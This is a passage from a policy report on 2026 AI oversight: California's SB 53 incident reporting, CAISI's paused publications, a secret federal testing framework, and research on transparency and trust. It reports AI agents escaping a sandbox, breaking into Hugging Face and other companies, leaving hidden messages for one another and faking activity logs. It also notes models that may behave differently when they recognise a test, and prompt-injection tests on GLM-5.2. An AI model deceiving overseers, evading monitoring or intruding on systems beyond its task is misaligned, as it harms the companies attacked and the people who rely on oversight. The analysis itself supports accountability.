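| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

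For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could still overturn the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, and that companies should meanwhile assume both states' requirements apply.

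Congress could override state laws directly, but in September 2026 Mission Local reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. In November, a Carnegie Endowment report still treated SB 53 as a law California was implementing.

Congress could override SB 53 without putting anything in its place. But SB 53 also offers a way to create a single national system without displacing state law. Cal OES can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and New York's new office will have a similar power, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer could then satisfy both states by meeting one federal standard. The June executive order on cyber testing would be a poor candidate for that standard because participation is voluntary.

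### How an incident would reach Sacramento

The Hugging Face break-in shows how California's reporting system works and where it can fail. If OpenAI had treated the break-in as a critical safety incident, its report would have passed through several stages.

The 15-day reporting period began only once OpenAI discovered the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. A developer that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time to report, and the period never starts for an incident it doesn't notice.

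OpenAI then had to decide whether the event was a critical safety incident under the law. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no public account suggests damage close to $1 billion. That rules out three of the law's four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that injures someone, a catastrophe that has happened, and a loss of control that injures someone.

The remaining kind, which is harder to dismiss, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, saying it expressly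 covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

If OpenAI had filed a report, it would have used the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

Suppose the description reads, "During internal work, an AI agent deleted part of its activity log." The agent may have been clearing out old files as instructed, or it may have been hiding an attempt to copy itself to another computer. To tell which, a reviewer would need to ask what instructions the agent had, which entries disappeared, whether its written reasoning mentioned the monitoring system, and how often the same thing happened in other runs. An emergency manager skilled at handling wildfires would have little idea which answers should cause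 alarm. Even an expert reviewer might not get the answers, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand logs or test the model.

Cal OES must review every developer report, and it or the attorney general may then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't get these reports through a records request, and even the version legislators see may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

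The state learned about the break-in from public announcements. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident had not met SB 53's threshold and that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow may be right about the threshold, but that depends on whether the agents' deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This is a technical judgement, and Snow did not explain how Cal OES had reached it.

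Snow also said that Cal OES had since briefed developers on their duties and was writing procedures for handling extreme incidents. The work was sensible, but the law had already been in effect for seven months.

Another gap is that SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below its computing threshold for frontier models, however serious the harm. Anthropic told the same hearing that one of the models involved in its own escapes from testing was not a frontier model.

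### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence on whether developers comply with SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She later asked Snow whether any reports had come through the portal, and Snow didn't give a number. If there have been no reports, it could mean that nothing serious has happened, that the reporting threshold is too high, or that companies aren't reporting incidents.

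From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. This may show legislators how many reports it received, but will be much less useful for working out which company has a recurring problem.

Outsiders have used public documents to accuse a developer of breaking the law at least once. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. The accusation doesn't establish a violation, and only the attorney general can take such a case to court.

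California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. But the first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If so, even the state's chief law enforcement officer struggled to get information that a stronger reporting law could have required OpenAI to disclose months earlier.

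Europe offers little evidence from enforcement yet, since the Commission's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic were still only planned in early December.

Research on what companies publish gives a somewhat clearer picture, although it mostly predates these laws. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their main models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may be due to tougher indicators, since the researchers had changed some of them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This wide range shows that companies disclosed very different amounts when disclosure was mostly voluntary, which made them hard to compare.

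The index counts what companies disclose but doesn't test whether it is accurate. The best evidence on accuracy is still METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration of its research, and that finding concerns only one section of one company's report.

### Whether disclosure makes governance work

Supporters expect disclosure to inform officials, make companies more careful and let outsiders check companies' claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report (Ziosi 2026), presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law produces evidence about AI risks that later laws can use. Several contributors and advisers have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic or OpenAI, but the report is fairly candid about the law's limits. It says California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

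The events of the summer give the supporters some good evidence. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found that its models had broken into three companies. A partner that ran the tests had left internet access on by mistake. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, told the Assembly hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted the search. If OpenAI had only reported the break-in confidentially to Cal OES, Anthropic might never have learned of it or run the search.

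Critics reply that most mandatory disclosure turns into boilerplate. SB 53 is open to this problem because it fines a company for breaking its own framework but sets few minimum standards for what the framework must promise. A promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of "at least 30 attempts at every dangerous task." Publication puts some pressure on companies, since customers and journalists can compare their promises. Even so, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED. A standard list of questions with required numbers, such as attempts per task and computing used, would make boilerplate much harder to write.

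Companies may also report selectively. OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face break-in, but in September Reuters linked the company to an undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, could examine only 18 days of activity in their outside investigation of the break-in, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the warning signs. SB 53 helps a little by banning materially false or misleading statements and protecting safety staff who know what the company left out, but neither measure is as reliable as an inspector who can ask for the missing records.

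Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold information. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires AI companies to describe their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A rival could learn something useful from a detailed list of datasets. But incident reports and safety tests seldom need to reveal how to build the model, and SB 53 lets companies redact details that would. As with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, the need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the information, but not to withhold it from everyone.

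Publishing the exact steps of an attack before anyone has fixed the security flaw would endanger people, so the full details should go first to those who can fix it. An agency that holds such details then has to guard them. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict internal-use reports to staff who need them, but a state emergency office may not be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The cost of compliance seems modest for the companies that bear most of it. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write reports, and SB 53 accepts the system cards that many developers already publish. Different deadlines in California, New York and Europe add work, but OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). Large companies may support rules partly because smaller rivals would find them harder to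 follow, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that stricter rules would be cheap for everyone.

A developer can disclose everything it knows and still mislead people if its own tests gave misleading results. Rost distinguishes ordinary secrecy from the problem of models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. An example of ordinary secrecy is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the method private, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if it were disclosed. If a frontier model behaved well in safety tests only because it recognised them, publishing every log would not let reviewers assess it in the same way. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, and may underrate what skilled readers could find in the logs. Incident reports are also less vulnerable to the problem, since many describe what a model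 did outside a test.

Reporting can achieve more when the recipient is able to use the reports, as with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of faulty devices in a database, employs reviewers who can assess most of the AI in the devices it authorises, and can order a recall. Rost rates its accountability "strong". Cal OES can receive a report about a frontier model, but SB 53 gives it neither a testing laboratory nor the power to take the model off the market.

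## Secrecy, publication and public trust

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, the pause was to last while agencies implemented the order. The pause came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal's unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

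### What CAISI stopped publishing

NIST's website lists several pieces of CAISI's work from after the instruction, so ABC News overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 17 July (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). A joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed within a week, and an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came later. CAISI also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

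None of the later items is about an American model, but CAISI has published some results for American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the scores of three American models for comparison. On a test of turning software flaws into attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent. Mythos's hacking ability was one of the reasons for the pause, and the government published this measure of it five weeks after the pause began.

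The instruction may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. The most recent pre-deployment test on NIST's list is a joint one with UK AISI, from before the American centre was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Since then, the evaluations on the list that name a developer are all of Chinese companies' models. CAISI therefore doesn't seem to have been publishing regular reports on unreleased American models, and the instruction may mainly have prevented it from starting.

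Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, found that the company's models repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as American models. On 13 August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about reports that CAISI no longer published such findings (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

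The GLM-5.2 assessment supports Khanna's complaint, since it has sections on general abilities, cyber skills, security and safeguards but none on censorship. However, CAISI had already left censorship out of the five fields it covered in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, more than a month before the instruction. The omission may therefore have a different cause, such as a decision to use scarce staff time for cyber tests.

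| Kind of publication | What happened after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports on American models | none on NIST's list, though some scores appear as comparisons |
| Reports on Chinese models' abilities | continued |
| Findings on censorship and propaganda | reportedly dropped, and absent from the GLM-5.2 assessment |
| Guidance on how to test models | continued |

### A testing framework that only participants can read

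The administration has also kept secret the voluntary testing framework it finished in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went over the framework with a larger group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that only companies in the process would get the details. The June order classifies the cyber benchmarking but doesn't require the administration to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

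In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House to explain how it evaluates models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Gao also reports that officials told the companies they would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for now, one of the few details to emerge from the meeting.

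CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

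Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government first responded with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record and reached an agreement with the government. But on 30 October the government declined to hand over the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

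The refusal came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its contents, which come to 60 pages:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework
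- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that identify the "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before its release

Even without their text, the messages show that officials began clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, and the first came the day before OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The White House denied that OpenAI needed permission for the general release, but the index suggests that the government approved who got access first.

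The government is withholding the framework itself on the grounds that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and an exemption that protects presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The protection for internal deliberation fits the May draft better than it fits a framework that officials call complete. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November, three months after the framework was finished.

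### Reasons to keep results secret

A detailed test report can help attackers. If testers publish the log of a model breaking into a simulated company, a criminal can copy the steps. If they publish a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has blocked it, anyone can use it.

Reports can also reveal intelligence. If a report includes a test question about one obscure step in making a nerve agent, readers can infer that the government thinks this step would stop an amateur. If a cyber test is based on a foreign intelligence service's methods, that service could learn from the report which of its methods American agencies have detected.

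Developers also have secrets to protect. The government says that its lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which competitors would want. And because CAISI gets unreleased models by agreement, a company that expects an embarrassing report might stop supplying them. This second argument for secrecy is stronger in the United States than in the European Union, where the AI Office can demand access. But a testing body that withholds findings to keep its access is letting the companies decide what the public learns.

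These arguments for secrecy are convincing for test questions, attack logs and unfixed flaws. They are weaker for overall scores, as the government implicitly accepted when it published Mythos Preview's score. They are weakest for procedures, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge a decision. If the seven-page framework includes a secret threshold, officials could black it out and release the rest.

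### Reasons to publish

Publishing an assessment lets other people find mistakes in it. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI explains that it ran a compressed version of the model because the developer, Z.ai, seems to serve the same version to its customers. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up, and it discloses that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without an instruction that Z.ai recommends. Anyone who thinks the comparison was unfair can download the model and repeat much of the work. But when the NSA classifies a benchmark result, only people with clearances can check it.

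Published evaluations also help buyers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. A company that wants a model to read its staff's email would also want to know about hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or document. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, the model resisted for longer than other open-weight models but less well than closed American ones.

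Perhaps the most useful finding for defenders is that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused during ten attack-development tasks that didn't state a bad motive. A hospital's security team can conclude that the model's refusals won't protect the hospital from a reasonably careful criminal.

The missing censorship tests have practical value for the same reason. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes researchers who asked a DeepSeek model about Uyghur detention camps. The model answered that there was no evidence they existed. A second model, distilled from the first, answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A company that builds on a Chinese model therefore can't assume either that the censorship has carried over or that it has gone. Outside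 researchers can test for this, but CAISI has already done such work, and its results carry a government's standing.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The headline of the press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), omits that qualification. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and AI companies, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign adversaries might steal American technology.

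Budd and Khanna belong to different parties and have somewhat different aims. Budd mainly wants research that helps American industry, while Khanna wants to know about Chinese propaganda and who is running CAISI. Neither asks in his letter for everything to be released, and neither pays much attention there to what Americans might want to know about American models.

Publication also makes it easier to hold officials to account. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out Protect Democracy's view that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. There is no public evidence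 that officials have corruptly favoured a company under the framework. But because the criteria are secret, a rejected company would struggle to show that officials had treated a competitor more leniently.

The secrecy already favours some companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the firms that have read the rules are mostly large and that the White House largely left out open-source developers. These developers lose little while the tests cover only closed models, but they may get no warning if that changes. A start-up with a strong closed model is worse off because it may have to approach the government without knowing whether the framework applies to it.

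### Options between full release and silence

The government could publish a summary of each assessment and classify the details. US intelligence agencies have sometimes released the main judgements of a secret assessment without the sources behind them. For an AI model, a summary could include the kinds of threat tested, the number of attempts, the type of access, the overall result and the testers' confidence in it. None of this would show a criminal how to carry out an attack. The summary should also list what the testers did not examine, or readers may take a good result on cyber tests as a general endorsement.

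Another option is to delay publication. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company first and publish later, often after 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. The deadline gives the company time for repairs but prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. CAISI could treat flaws in a model's safeguards the same way, with extensions for unusually dangerous ones. A fixed deadline works less well for findings about a model's abilities, because a developer can't patch a general skill at chemistry, and some of those findings may have to stay secret for years.

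Where even a delayed summary would reveal too much, people with security clearances could check the work on the public's behalf. Congress has committees and auditors who handle secrets, and the federally funded research centres discussed earlier employ technical staff with clearances. Reviewers should be able to see the logs and state publicly whether the official summary is fair. They should also have the technical skill to notice weak elicitation, and they should not answer to the officials whose work they review, so that the public doesn't have to take their judgement on faith.

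The government could also keep a public register of the models it has tested, with dates and any delay or restriction that followed. If a company objected that the existence of an unreleased model was confidential, officials could add the entry on release day. Although readers could not judge the quality of the tests from the register, they could see if a developer had stopped cooperating, or if officials kept reviewing one company for a month and another for two days.

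### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill wants people to place trust well, which sometimes means trusting less. O'Neill therefore thinks that building public trust, a common justification for transparency, is the wrong aim. In *A Question of Trust*, a series of BBC lectures from 2002, and in later work, O'Neill distinguishes trust, an attitude people have towards someone, from trustworthiness, a quality of the person or institution they are judging. People who trust a charming fraudster or distrust an honest mechanic are making a mistake. An institution is trustworthy in some matter if it is honest, competent and reliable in it.

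CAISI could be trustworthy in its cyber tests and much less so on questions it has no staff to study. A sensible citizen might believe its figures for GLM-5.2 but doubt an official who said American models were safe in general.

O'Neill also argues that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency removes secrecy but not necessarily deception. Selective publication can mislead even when every figure is accurate. CAISI currently publishes detailed faults in Chinese models but only comparison scores for American ones, so readers may come away with more confidence in American models than they have evidence for. If they later learned that officials had known about a serious fault in an American model and not published it, they would have good reason to distrust the accurate reports too.

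A government that wants public trust to be well placed has to give people a way to tell good testing from bad, including its own testing. Reassuring announcements could increase trust without doing this, at least until something went wrong.

### How much confidence people have

Surveys from before the incidents of summer 2026 found little confidence in either companies or the US government. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Another Pew survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

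In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked 3,128 American adults who should test AI for safety. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 whether they would trust an AI system more if it had safeguards such as human oversight, reliability monitoring and independent checks.

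| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | the government's ability to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or no confidence |
| Pew, United States | companies' responsible development and use of AI | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Pew, 25 countries | own country's ability to regulate AI effectively | median of 55% trusted it, but 44% in the US |
| Gallup, United States | who should test AI for safety | 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government |
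| Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | effect of oversight and independent checks | 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI |

Some of these answers differ by party. In Pew's international survey, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent on the Democratic side. Pew carried out the survey after Trump returned to office, so the gap may partly reflect opinions of him. The parties were closer on whether rules should exist. Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development.

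These figures show how people feel about a government, and only indirectly whether it deserves their trust. Few respondents could have known much about CAISI, and the events of 2026 may have changed opinions substantially. The Brennan Center argued in June that cuts to federal agencies, contradictory policies and the influence of outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. These are reasons for trust to fall, but the surveys above are too old to show whether it did.

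The Gallup and KPMG results suggest that people want independent testing. They don't show that testing would change people's minds, because people don't always react to a measure the way they predict. To find out whether it would, researchers have to give some people information about the testing, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups.

### Experiments on disclosure and labels

Experiments on disclosure have mixed results, and some find that it lowers trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged someone who had used AI for a task, such as a professor who used it in grading. Participants consistently trusted the person less if the person admitted using AI, but trust fell further when somebody else exposed it.

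In *"Or they could just not use it?"*, Toff and Simon found something similar with journalism. They showed 1,483 Americans news articles, some labelled as AI-generated. Readers trusted the labelled articles less, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate. Listing an article's sources largely removed the effect. A label seems to make people more suspicious when it comes without sources they could check.

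Disclosing more detail doesn't always increase trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course where students marked each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the process less. Explaining how the adjustment worked restored their trust, but adding the raw marks to the explanation removed this benefit. Neither the explanation nor the raw marks had much effect on students who got roughly the mark they expected.

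Trust can also rise when it shouldn't. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

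Independent certification has had better results. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems in several situations with higher and lower stakes. A label showing that an auditor had checked the system raised people's trust and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. That is encouraging for independent testing, but participants saw only the label and not the audit behind it, so a label from a careless auditor might have raised trust just as much.

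Research on governments bears more directly on what officials should publish. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, compared the Netherlands and South Korea and found that transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen's later study of automated decisions about visas and welfare fraud, found that explaining a decision did more for trust than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects differed between the visa and welfare fraud decisions.

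All these experiments are only analogous to the governance of frontier models, and none compared a published CAISI assessment with a secret one. An essay mark affects one student, who can judge whether it seems fair, but hardly anyone can judge for themselves whether a model would help to make a weapon. The surveys about regulation and testing are more directly relevant, but they measure opinions rather than the effect of disclosure.

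### When transparency can earn trust

Publishing more information can raise public trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, and any increase may be undeserved. Transparency is more likely to produce deserved trust if people can understand the information, someone credible has checked it, and bad findings lead to action.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does well on the first of these. It opens with a page of findings in fairly plain language that a hospital manager can read. The technical details are in an appendix, where a security researcher can look up how CAISI configured the model. By comparison, 132 redacted pages give the public almost no information.

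Checking matters because most people will never read the appendix. They rely on researchers, journalists or security companies that can check the claims and have something to lose if they are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI entirely on "institutional faith". GLM-5.2 is easier to check because outsiders can download it. For an unreleased American model, a cleared reviewer or an outside evaluator would still need to vouch for a published summary.

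Acting on findings is the hardest condition to meet. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with cyberattacks, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can still influence what the government buys, since NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. If CAISI publicly reported a serious fault and agencies bought the model anyway without explanation, people would be right to trust the process less.

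In June, the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but published no technical findings. Anthropic described what CAISI's researchers thought of the safeguards, but CAISI released no assessment that would let anyone confirm that account. The public therefore had to rely on the company selling the model for the government's opinion of it.

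## How the gaps interact, and which proposals would close them

The trouble over Anthropic's models in June seems to have come more from gaps in authority and transparency than from a shortage of testers. No rule required officials to consult CAISI, and they apparently didn't ask it how much the reported flaw mattered before taking Fable 5 offline. More testers at CAISI might therefore have changed nothing. CAISI's findings also stayed inside the government, so outsiders had little chance to correct a mistake.

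The benefit of closing one gap depends on whether the government has also closed the others. Excellent testers achieve little if developers can ignore them, and a power to delay models is of limited use to officials who can't tell which ones to delay.

The evidence is thinner for the stronger claim that each gap makes the others harder to close. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that policymakers seldom get briefings on frontier AI because the government has too few experts to give them, and that these briefings tend to be "high-level and sanitized". A shortage of testers therefore also keeps lawmakers uninformed. When a House committee discussed CAISI's budget in June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House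 Science* (2026). Earlier that month, the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Fuller reporting might have helped the committee judge what more money would buy, though the cost of any new agency is hard to estimate and Obernolte didn't blame secrecy.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, delaying a safe one does 5, and delaying a dangerous one does none. These figures are all invented.

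If the government has no power to delay the release, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Even a perfect test can't change that figure, because the model comes out whatever the test finds.

A government that has the power to delay models but no way to test them has to treat every model alike. Delaying them all gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is much lower than 10, although nine out of ten delays are unnecessary.

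If the government has a test that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of model, and can delay any model that fails, the expected loss falls to 1.45. Missing one dangerous model in ten adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 to the expected loss, and delaying one safe model in ten adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45.

A weaker test might clear safe models just as reliably but catch only half of the dangerous ones. The missed models would then account for 5 of a total loss of 5.45. Delaying every model gives a loss of 4.5, so a sensible government would ignore the test and delay them all.

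More generally, if a test catches a share d of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones, the expected loss from acting on it is 10(1 − d) + 0.45. The test is worth using only if this is less than 4.5, which requires d to be above 0.595, or about 60 percent. A government that paid to improve its tests from 30 percent to 50 percent would gain nothing, because the tests would still not be worth using.

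Disclosure and access help by raising d. Suppose skilled testers catch 50 percent of dangerous models when they can use only the public interface. If the developer also gives them a version without safeguards, they catch 75 percent and the loss falls to 2.95. If it adds usage logs and its internal test records, they catch 90 percent and the loss falls to 1.45. All the extra access together is worth 3.05 to a government that can delay a model, but nothing to one that lacks that power or has nobody who can read the logs.

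The example understates the value of voluntary testing, because developers may act on a warning without being forced to. They have reportedly fixed faults that UK AISI found before release. If developers acted on two out of three failed tests, the 90 percent test would cut the loss from 10 to 4.3 without any legal power, slightly below the loss under a government that has the power but no test. Cooperation therefore partly substitutes for authority, as long as developers keep cooperating.

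The results also depend heavily on how likely the model is to be dangerous. The table compares the original 10 percent probability with a 1 percent probability, and assumes that the government always makes the best choice available.

| What the government has | Expected loss if 10% of models are dangerous | Expected loss if 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No power to delay | 10 | 1 |
| Power but no test | 4.5 (delays everything) | 1 (delays nothing) |
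| Power and the weak test | 4.5 (ignores the test) | 0.995 |
| Power and the 90% test | 1.45 | 0.595 |

If 10 percent of models are dangerous, the power to delay accounts for most of the improvement by itself. If only 1 percent are, that power doesn't help without a test, and delaying every model would raise the loss to 4.95, almost five times the loss from doing nothing. Even with the good test, 11 out of 12 models that failed would then be safe. Some of the disagreement about whether to give the government more power is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous the next models will be.

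The example is simpler than real decisions. Models don't divide neatly into safe and dangerous, officials can restrict a model without stopping it, and nobody knows how much harm each choice would cause. The example also assumes that the government uses its power sensibly, and the events of June give some reason to doubt that.

### Proposals to pay for testers

Proposals to strengthen CAISI have support from people who disagree about regulation. OpenAI wants the centre to have a bigger role. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity.

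The bill furthest along in Congress is Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act. It would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provides now. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

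Even if Congress authorises money for CAISI, it has to appropriate it in a separate bill. According to the Institute for Progress, President Trump's budget for 2027 requested $27 million for CAISI, which is more than Obernolte's bill would authorise. But the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its Commerce Department spending bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The technology loan that had been topping up CAISI's budget covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the centre may already have lost that money.

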